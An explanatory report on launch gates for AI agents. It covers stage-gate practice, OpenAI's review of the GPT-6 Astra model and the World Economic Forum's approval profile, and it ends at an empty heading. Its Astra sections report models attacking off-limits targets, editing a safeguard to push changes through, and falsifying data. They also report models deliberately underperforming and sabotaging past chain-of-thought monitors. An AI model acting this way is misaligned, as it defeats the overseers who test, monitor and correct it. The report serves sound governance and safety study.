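# How organisations decide whether to launch, limit or hold back autonomous AI agents

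## What a launch decision is, and who makes it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to act, for example to run code, send messages or move money. A launch decision settles whether an agent goes into use, and on what terms. Two kinds of organisation make these decisions. Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and release the models that agents run on. Deployers, which might be banks, hospitals or tax offices, use agents in their own operations or services.

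Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and an agent and a chatbot can use the same model. The difference is that an agent has permission to act. If a chatbot gets a shop's returns policy wrong, the reader may still check the answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake and has access to the payment system sends the money. Staff can reverse some actions, but they can't unsend an email and may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies produced with the consultancy Capgemini, distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent works out its own steps, from authority, the permissions it holds. An agent that plans freely but can only read files has much autonomy and little authority. Companies in the Forum's working group understood what their agents could do, but had more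 trouble defining what an agent should have permission to do in a particular job.

Companies have long approved ordinary software that moves money. Such software follows steps its programmers wrote, so a tester who has checked a step can usually expect the same result next time. An agent's model chooses each step as it goes and may choose differently when it meets the same case again, so one good run is weak evidence about later runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved. It cautions that the model would not necessarily repeat the misbehaviour, partly because of randomness.

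The model may also change after approval. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, all with agents in use or in pilots. Seventeen relied on closed models, whose inner workings the developer does not disclose. Teams had built their prompts and tests around the behaviour of one model, and a newer model could break a working agent, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones. An approval therefore covers a specific model with specific instructions, tools and permissions. When any of these changes, the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply, which is why the World Economic Forum wants each deployment to have a named person who approves material changes.

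### Where a gate can stand

A gate is a point that a project may not pass until named people have reviewed specified evidence and agreed that the project can continue. Organisations can place gates at four points between a model's training and a deployer's daily work.

A developer can require a safety check before training continues, because a model in training may already have access to tools and networks and so be able to do damage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on a frontier model. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI says it is still working towards that standard, but it has paused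 training on safety grounds. Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, a news article, quotes the company as saying that it paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run remained on hold. In August 2026 OpenAI also kept a significant number of other workloads paused until they met a new security standard.

Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model before, or without, its public release. A developer can reverse a decision to deploy internally, as OpenAI did in an episode it described in July 2026. The company gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, then paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after writing new tests and adding monitoring.

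Public release is the decision point that outsiders know best. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability defined in advance, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Other developers have comparable policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies tend to share.

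The deployer makes the final launch decision. A developer can test a model's general abilities and conduct, but it does not know a retailer's refund rules or which systems the retailer will connect. The World Economic Forum notes that the same agent can carry quite different risks depending on its tools, its memory and the checks around its important actions. It proposes a decision point at the end of each of three phases: design, preparation for use, and live operation. Many deployers also launch in stages. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often gave an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and more people were available to notice them.

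### The stage-gate method

Gates are much older than AI agents. The best-known version is "stage-gate", a product development method from Robert Cooper, a business professor at McMaster University in Canada. His term first appeared in print in 1988, and *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the method as a new tool for managing new products.

Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* sets out the current form of the process. A project moves from an idea through five stages of work: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage there is a gate, to which the team brings deliverables specified in advance, such as test results and a financial analysis. Senior managers, called gatekeepers, use set criteria to judge the project's readiness for the next stage and its value to the business. They then choose between go, kill, hold and recycle. If they choose go, they also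 commit money and staff to the next stage and set a date for the next gate. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets grow as the players gain information.

*Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) adds a fifth outcome, the conditional go, which approves a project provided that certain events occur or the team completes certain actions. The possible decisions about an agent match this list fairly closely.

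| Verdict on an agent | Meaning | Nearest stage-gate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The agent goes into use as proposed | Go |
| Limited release | A launch with restrictions on users, tasks, permissions or volume | Conditional go |
| Hold | No launch for now, with or without a new date | Hold or recycle |
| Cancellation | The organisation drops the project | Kill |
| Withdrawal | Removal from use, or a return to an earlier version, after launch | None |

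Cooper and Edgett use "hold" when a project is sound but badly timed, or when better projects need the same resources, and "recycle" when the team's deliverables are missing or substandard. With agents, "hold" covers both situations. Cooper's model has no counterpart to withdrawal because its last gate comes before launch. After that gate, the team monitors the product and completes a review. Cooper's gatekeepers mainly ask whether a project deserves more investment, but people who approve an agent must also ask whom it could harm, including people who have no stake in the project's success.

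The standard complaint about the method is that many gates never stop a project. Cooper makes this complaint himself in an article on overcrowded project pipelines, writing that managers rarely use the kill option and that in many firms nobody ever intended to kill a project once it was under way. After the first decision to go ahead, the gates amount to little more than progress meetings. Schmidt's *Gate Decisions* quotes Cooper's 1993 comparison of projects to an express train that slows down at the stations but is never meant to stop before market launch.

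Cooper and Edgett surveyed 211 businesses and found that gate meetings did not produce decisions in about half of them. Of the businesses with the best results from new products, 85% had defined criteria for go and kill decisions, compared with a quarter of those with the worst. The firms rated themselves, so the survey cannot establish that good gates caused the good results, and both men lead organisations that promote the stage-gate method. Outside those organisations, *Make milestones matter with 'decision gates'*, a McKinsey article (Gupta, Smits and Weig, 2017), also found that stage-gate meetings too often did little more than review a product's maturity. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' professional association, PDMA, describes a different fault, in which teams work towards passing the gate at the expense of building and testing the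 product.

A launch review that has never rejected anything may still do some good, since teams may fix faults or abandon weak projects before they reach it. To find out whether this happened, one would need to know what teams changed because a review was coming, which the list of decisions alone doesn't show.

### False passes and false holds

Gatekeepers who are willing to stop a project can still stop the wrong one. A false pass is the approval of an agent that is not fit to launch. A false hold is the delay or rejection of an agent that was fit. Product developers have plenty of experience of something like the false pass: Cooper cites an estimate that of every four projects entering full development, one succeeds commercially, while the rest end in cancellation or fail in the market. (Some of the failures were presumably reasonable bets when managers made them, so the ratio overstates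 the number of bad decisions.)

Reducing false passes tends to increase false holds, and vice versa, because reviewers have to infer fitness from test results, and the results of fit and unfit agents overlap. In an invented example, a company reviews ten fit agents and ten unfit ones and gives each a score out of 100. With a pass mark of 80, nine fit agents and three unfit ones pass, which makes three false passes and one false hold. If the company raises the mark to 90, six fit agents and one unfit one pass, which makes one false pass and four false holds.

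Better evidence can reduce both errors because it separates the two sets of scores. A limited release instead narrows what the agent must be fit to do. An agent that is unfit to make large payments may be fit to make small ones. OpenAI faced a related trade-off after it paused internal access to its long-running model. It made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative, then kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the protection.

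A false pass is also easier to notice than a false hold. It may show up as an escaped failure, which is a fault that was present at launch, that the review missed and that later appeared in use. After a false hold, the only sign is usually that the agent has not done the work it could have done. However, a mistake in use does not prove that the approval was wrong, because an organisation may knowingly accept a small rate of error, as it does with its human staff.

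### A refund agent

A hypothetical retailer wants an agent to handle its refund requests, about 20,000 a month. Until now, employees have decided every case. The retailer pays a developer for access to a model, and its own engineers connect the model to the order records and the payment system. The retailer sorts the agent's possible actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, as the World Economic Forum recommends.

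| Permission | Actions |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Read the customer's messages and that customer's orders; refund up to $100 to the original means of payment; explain the decision to the customer |
| Conditional on an employee's approval | Refund more than $100; make a second refund on the same order; depart from the returns policy |
| Prohibited | Send money to any other account; change a customer's personal or payment details; open another customer's records; alter its own limits |

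The payment system enforces the $100 limit by rejecting anything larger. An instruction to the model would be weaker, since the model might misread it or a customer might persuade the agent to ignore it. The rule on second refunds stops the agent from settling a $270 claim in three payments of $90 without an employee seeing it.

Much can still go wrong within these limits. The agent may pay a customer who is owed nothing, refuse a valid claim or get the amount wrong. A fraudster may hide instructions to the agent in a message or in a photograph of damaged goods. A fault in the access controls may let the agent reveal one customer's address to another. The retailer can correct a wrongful refusal with an apology and a payment, but it will struggle to recover money from a fraudster and cannot undo the disclosure of an address. Even one error in every thousand cases would mean about 20 errors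 a month.

Four people must approve the launch. The head of customer service owns the agent and answers for its results, but her department would benefit from the savings, so her approval alone is not enough. The finance director approves the refund limit and the total sum at risk. The head of security approves the agent's access to systems and personal data, and the head of legal and compliance approves its rules for refusing claims. Any of the four can hold the launch. The engineers supply test results and experienced refund staff define what counts as a correct decision, but neither group has a vote.

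The same four must approve again if the developer replaces the model, the retailer wants to raise the $100 limit, or the agent is to serve customers in another country. The supervisor on duty can withdraw the agent without a meeting by switching it off and sending its cases back to employees.

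## How AI developers review a model before release

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much damage the model could do and whether the protections around it are strong enough. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires a separate written report on each question. The framework covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A refund agent that overpaid every customer would fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles lesser harms through other safety work.

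### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and defines two thresholds for each. In shortened form, they are:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of exploitable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
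| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases any model that reaches its High capability level. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

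OpenAI reviews every frontier model it intends to release. It also reviews agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only its own staff will use them, and major changes to the terms on which it offers an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. If it is unclear whether the rules apply, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides.

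OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Because a determined attacker would look for ways around the model's refusals, OpenAI tries to test a version that seldom refuses and gives it the best tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to draw out more of the model's capabilities. The scores go into a capabilities report, which the advisory group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs a "deep dive", which can include laboratory studies and tests by outside experts.

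Developers have to use judgement when interpreting test scores, as the biology results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra passed the indicative threshold for High on three of four tests. One of the three was a set of 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly and refused many of the other questions. As a precaution, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. It treated Astra as High in biology, but noted that two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative. The thresholds for Critical were harder to set. For three new tests, OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts and called the resulting thresholds preliminary. Astra fell short of the Critical threshold on those three tests and on an older one.

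If a model has crossed a threshold, the advisory group also needs a safeguards report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. OpenAI considers two routes to harm. A malicious user might misuse the model, or the model might cause harm on its own because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developer and users intend. To address misuse, OpenAI could argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address misalignment, it could argue that the model dependably follows instructions or lacks the permissions to do serious damage.

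The advisory group can then recommend deployment or ask for more evidence. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or a more restricted launch. Under the framework, its demands should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

### Who can overrule whom

The advisory group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership but cannot stop a launch. Leadership, for this purpose, is the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. It makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can reject the group's advice or decide without the group, which OpenAI states has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

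OpenAI's board of directors oversees the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the board's approval before launch, so the board may have to act afterwards. The people at OpenAI who assess the evidence most closely can give their views but cannot block a launch, whereas any one of four people could hold the launch in the retailer's review of its refund agent.

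OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. A chief executive would therefore find it hard to override the group without staff noticing. For major launches, OpenAI has also committed to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise them.

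OpenAI notes that its pair of reports parallels Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which abilities to track. METR compared developers' policies and found that they tend to set out when testing must happen, promise tests that do not understate a model's abilities, and provide for internal and external oversight. METR adds that each policy still reflects a distinct approach. Under a shared heading such as "accountability", one company might let its internal overseers block a release while another might only let them comment.

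### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers two risks that the Preparedness Framework does not track as such: harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. When OpenAI accepts a risk under the new framework, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. On publishing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

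By August this approach needed revision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident in which the company's models broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and early signs that Astra might reach Critical. OpenAI was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which is considerable for a company whose main constraint is often computing power.

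The most important addition to the launch process was a check before internal use. OpenAI's staff can now use an Astra model widely as a coding agent only after a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a set of tests of the model's conduct. A period of restricted use follows the evaluation. Monitoring covers every use in which the model has tools, and it alerts people who can stop the work. The 2025 framework already required safeguards before large-scale internal use of some models, but they were triggered by a model's ability. The new evaluation examines how the model behaves, which matters because an agent inside the company may have access to the company's code and security systems.

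In November OpenAI described three stages of precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company says it contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment after external release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training takes place without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. On 16 November, two days before it published the three-stage account, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards.

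The 2025 framework bases precautions mainly on what a model can do, while the November account bases them on where the model is. The two are compatible, but the account's stages cover a case that the framework's thresholds handle badly, in which a model does damage before anyone has finished measuring its abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra: the Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert judgement. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

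OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a danger, which is a much lower bar than having shown one. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the designation, based on evidence described in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) and the system card. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working attack. The score probably overstates Astra's ability, because some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20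 serious flaws that became public only after the cutoff for Astra's training data. Astra again far outperformed Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

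Tests by an outside security company, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and one browser and one operating system are not obviously many. OpenAI could have argued for leaving Astra at High, but it chose the more cautious reading.

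The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical standard". OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In mid-August, when Astra was already a candidate, OpenAI was still rewriting it. The company had paused some training and held back some larger runs, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

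OpenAI's announcement of 1 September describes the safeguards for one model, Astra, but gives no general standard by which an outsider could judge them. The August security requirements could be read as that standard, since OpenAI paused the work that fell short of them. In the announcement, OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the public learned on the same day that the model was Critical and that OpenAI considered it fit for release.

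### GPT-6 Astra: the test results

OpenAI supported its verdict largely by comparing Astra with Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prohibited cyber requests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked off-limits targets during very hard cyber tasks | 56% | None |
| Tried to get past an obstacle such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past a block by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | None |
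| Caused harmful or unauthorised outcomes in simulated office work, under the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated internal tasks | 73 | 34 |

The refusal rates come from tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The comparison may overstate the gain. OpenAI says in the system card that older models do worse in a similar set of tests because the prompts were built to defeat them. Refusal is one of several protections. Automated monitors scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Four outside companies tried to find jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards while leaving the model useful to an attacker, and none succeeded by OpenAI's criteria.

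The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to create the test with off-limits targets. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and placed a second, easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, where a model could steal the answer without solving the problem. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the easier target in 56% of tests (55.4% in the system card). Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of this test, so the result is some evidence that its better conduct carries over to new situations. However, the test involved only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

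The simulation came closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks in which its staff had used Codex, its coding agent, and removed the last step of each conversation. Sol and Astra each generated a new last step, while another model imitated the tools' responses. A monitor graded each model's conduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan, and neither model reached it.

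Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or about one in 1,600 tasks. In one case, a user asked it to deploy emergency changes. A safeguard blocked changes that had not gone through the main code branch, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, even though its overall record was better.

Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the simulation. It expressed some awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

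Outside testers were more guarded. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. With an explicit ban, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The difference matters to deployers because Astra was much safer when its instructions spelled out the limits. Astra often identified the exercises as possible simulations, and the institute could not yet tell how far this affected its behaviour.

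Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested and because the time was short.

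### What had worsened, and why OpenAI went ahead

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, lists one clear step backwards in Astra, which was harder to monitor than Sol. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra's was often shorter and less revealing, and Astra had more control over its content. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests the problem mostly concerns tasks that need little written reasoning.

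This affects the rest of the safety case for Astra, because monitors graded the simulation largely by reading the chain of thought, and monitoring is also meant to stop Astra if it misbehaves in use. OpenAI responds that it relies first on Astra's good conduct and second on monitoring. Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol, and the evasion appeared mainly when testers had asked for it. Monitors also did much better when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on tests of conduct when one way of checking those tests has become weaker.

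OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of this kind "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the ability to reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitors, as one sign of the second of three tiers of loss-of-control risk. But OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, so they give only loose guidance on how such a finding should affect a launch.

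On 3 September OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly but hold back its strongest cyber functions. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 92% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw) with Daybreak Blue access, compared with 2.4% with standard access. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and the monitoring system can pause a task that looks unauthorised.

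OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause legitimate users more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including interruptions to long tasks that had nothing to do with security. These interruptions are small-scale false holds, since each affects a single task, while delaying the whole model would have affected every user. Later that month, the company did hold back a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

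### What the documents leave to judgement

Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group must decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't specify what probability of such harm would be too high. Its examples of suitable safeguards are not meant as a definitive checklist. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI may under certain conditions relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similarly imprecise terms, including "acceptable" levels of risk, "appropriate" safety margins and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

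Developers have good reasons not to decide by formula. Several of the tests for Astra were out of date or unreliable by the time OpenAI ran them. A rule based on ExploitBench alone would have rewarded memory as well as skill, and one based on the raw score on the laboratory questions would have missed a possible danger. Using judgement also let OpenAI treat Astra as potentially Critical weeks before it had firm evidence.

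The same freedom also lets executives who want to launch look at the results before deciding what counts as sufficient, and at OpenAI the executive who makes the final decision also appoints the advisers. The framework partly addresses this by requiring OpenAI to choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and a level it must reach. Publishing those levels would let outsiders check the decision against them. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September gave refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, Sol, but no minimum rate for release.

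## How companies and public bodies approve an agent for use

Each organisation that deploys an agent has to decide for itself what the agent may do, usually with staff from several departments who each know part of the answer. A developer's tests can't determine, for example, whether a benefits office should let an agent write to claimants.

The World Economic Forum has proposed a standard document for approving agents, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Each profile has seven sections and authorises one agent for one workflow, so a company that used the same agent for refunds and for supplier invoices would need two profiles. A developer's system card describes a model and its tests, and the ACAP adds what the deployer allows the agent to do, how the deployer enforces those limits and who is accountable for the results.

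| Section | What it records | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits and owner | Settles refund requests and nothing else; the head of customer service owns it |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data, countries | Order records and payment system; names, addresses and photographs; one country |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint for each serious one | Pays up to $100 alone; an employee approves anything larger |
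| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing the limits | The payment system rejects any larger refund from the agent |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Evidence needed for launch, and later for wider powers | Results on past claims; three months of live results before any higher limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Conduct in use and every material change | Weekly sample of decisions; version of the model |
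| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates and triggers for a new approval | Four department heads; review every six months |

The Forum presents the ACAP as an early contribution towards a standard, and reports no data on whether companies that use it make better decisions. It based the document on workshops and interviews with a working group that includes companies that sell AI agents.

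### The proposal and the risk tier

The department that wants the agent writes the proposal, and its head normally signs as the owner. The Forum recommends that the department first show that the job needs an agent, which means that someone can define success without specifying every step. If the steps are fixed, ordinary automation is more predictable and easier to maintain. The proposal should also state the expected benefit, so that people can judge whether it justifies the work of governing the agent. For a first project, the Forum recommends a job in which mistakes are minor and reversible and people already agree on what a good result looks like. Small refunds fit fairly well, because the retailer has years of past decisions to compare with the agent's.

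Some agents never go through this step. Employees can now build simple agents with little or no programming, and a useful one may spread among colleagues without anyone having proposed it. The Forum wants such an agent to enter the formal process once it connects to company systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious effects. Somebody has to notice when this happens, and a register compiled from completed profiles won't help because it lists only declared agents.

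The person accountable for risk then assigns the agent to a risk tier, which determines how much evidence the reviewers need and who has to approve. The Forum places this step after the technical design, which affects the risk. Reviewers consider how the agent could cause harm, for example through fraud or a privacy breach, and whether it works inside one organisation, with other organisations on a shared platform, or across platforms that no single authority controls. The Forum leaves the tiers themselves to each organisation and suggests matching them to the risk categories and approval limits it already uses. The retailer might tier four versions of its agent like this:

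| Version | Autonomy | Authority | Plausible bad outcome | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies for staff | Plans its own research | Reads orders | An employee sends a wrong answer | Head of customer service |
| Prepares small refunds | Plans, then waits for an employee | Pays up to $100 after approval | Employees approve bad claims out of habit | Customer service and finance |
| Pays small refunds | Acts without waiting | Pays up to $100 | Fraudsters collect many small sums | All four department heads |
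| Pays any refund | Acts without waiting | Pays any sum to any account | A single large theft | Refused |

All four versions could run on the same model, so a tier based on model capability would group them together. The second and third versions can pay the same sums and differ only in autonomy, but that difference alone adds two approvers.

A tier can also become outdated without anyone deciding to change it. If staff start sending the refund agent warranty claims, which involve larger sums and different rules, its assessment no longer covers the work it does. To prevent this "silent scope creep", the Forum asks for a written list of changes that would take the agent outside its intended use.

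### Security, privacy and legal review

The security team needs the technical design, including every system the agent can reach and the credentials it uses. In the Forum's version, the design passes only if a technical control enforces each limit on the agent's authority and no critical limit depends solely on another AI system watching the agent. The team also considers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and ways the agent's tools could leak data. The Forum warns that standard model tests often miss such risks, so a security head who approves an agent based only on a good system card from the developer skips much of the review.

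Approval is more complicated when agents call on other agents. If the refund agent asks a delivery agent to trace a parcel, the Forum's rule allows the delivery agent to do only what both agents have permission to do. Otherwise the refund agent could use the delivery agent to open records that are closed to it. The Forum also wants organisations to authorise cooperating agents as one system, because agents that each passed their own review may still break a policy when they work together.

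The privacy review can draw on a useful list of questions from American banking. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises a regulator's framework for AI, which the regulator now calls "super intelligence". The questions cover which data the system uses, how long the bank keeps it, what the supplier may do with it and whether it crosses a border. The bank may also have to consider data that the system creates, such as logs and records of prompts, which a privacy officer would miss by checking only the customer database. The legal team checks the agent's rules against the organisation's duties to the people affected, which in the retailer's case means checking the grounds on which the agent may refuse a refund.

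Tools added later can bypass all these reviews, because an engineer can often connect an agent to a new system without changing the model or how the agent looks to users. The Forum therefore wants the profile to list each connection made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, along with its scope and the conditions for disconnecting it.

### The pilot and the decision to go live

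The Forum recommends that the agent first work in a sandbox that resembles the live system but prevents irreversible actions. Testers give it incomplete information, make its tools fail and attack it. They also rehearse the human response, in which an alarm goes off, the person on call pauses the agent and staff take over its cases. A team in a hurry may skip the rehearsal, which is a mistake because the approvers are relying on people to step in when the agent fails.

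The approvers then receive the test results, the pass marks set during the design phase and proof that the organisation can pause the agent and cut off its access. The agent's owner and the person accountable for risk must both sign, and some tiers also require security or compliance staff to sign. The risk owner therefore has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. How much more depends on who settles disagreements between the risk owner and the operations owner, which the Forum tells organisations to decide in advance. If that person is an executive who wants the savings, they may overrule the risk owner.

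Many approvals depend on a promise that employees will check the agent's most serious actions. If a tenth of the retailer's 20,000 monthly requests need an employee's approval, that is about 90 each working day, or three hours of work at two minutes each. After some weeks of sound recommendations, the employee may well stop reading them. The Forum suggests rotating the reviewers, testing them with cases whose right answer is known, and saving human review for the actions that matter most. At high volume, it accepts fixed software rules as checkpoints in place of human review.

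In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems, 36% of respondents said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution. Another 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% that people step in only after an alert. These answers don't show how many organisations supervise their AI badly, because approving every harmless action would be wasteful. A bigger worry is that 20% did not know how humans oversee the AI, since a committee can't rely on human supervision if nobody can describe it.

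### Approval after a change

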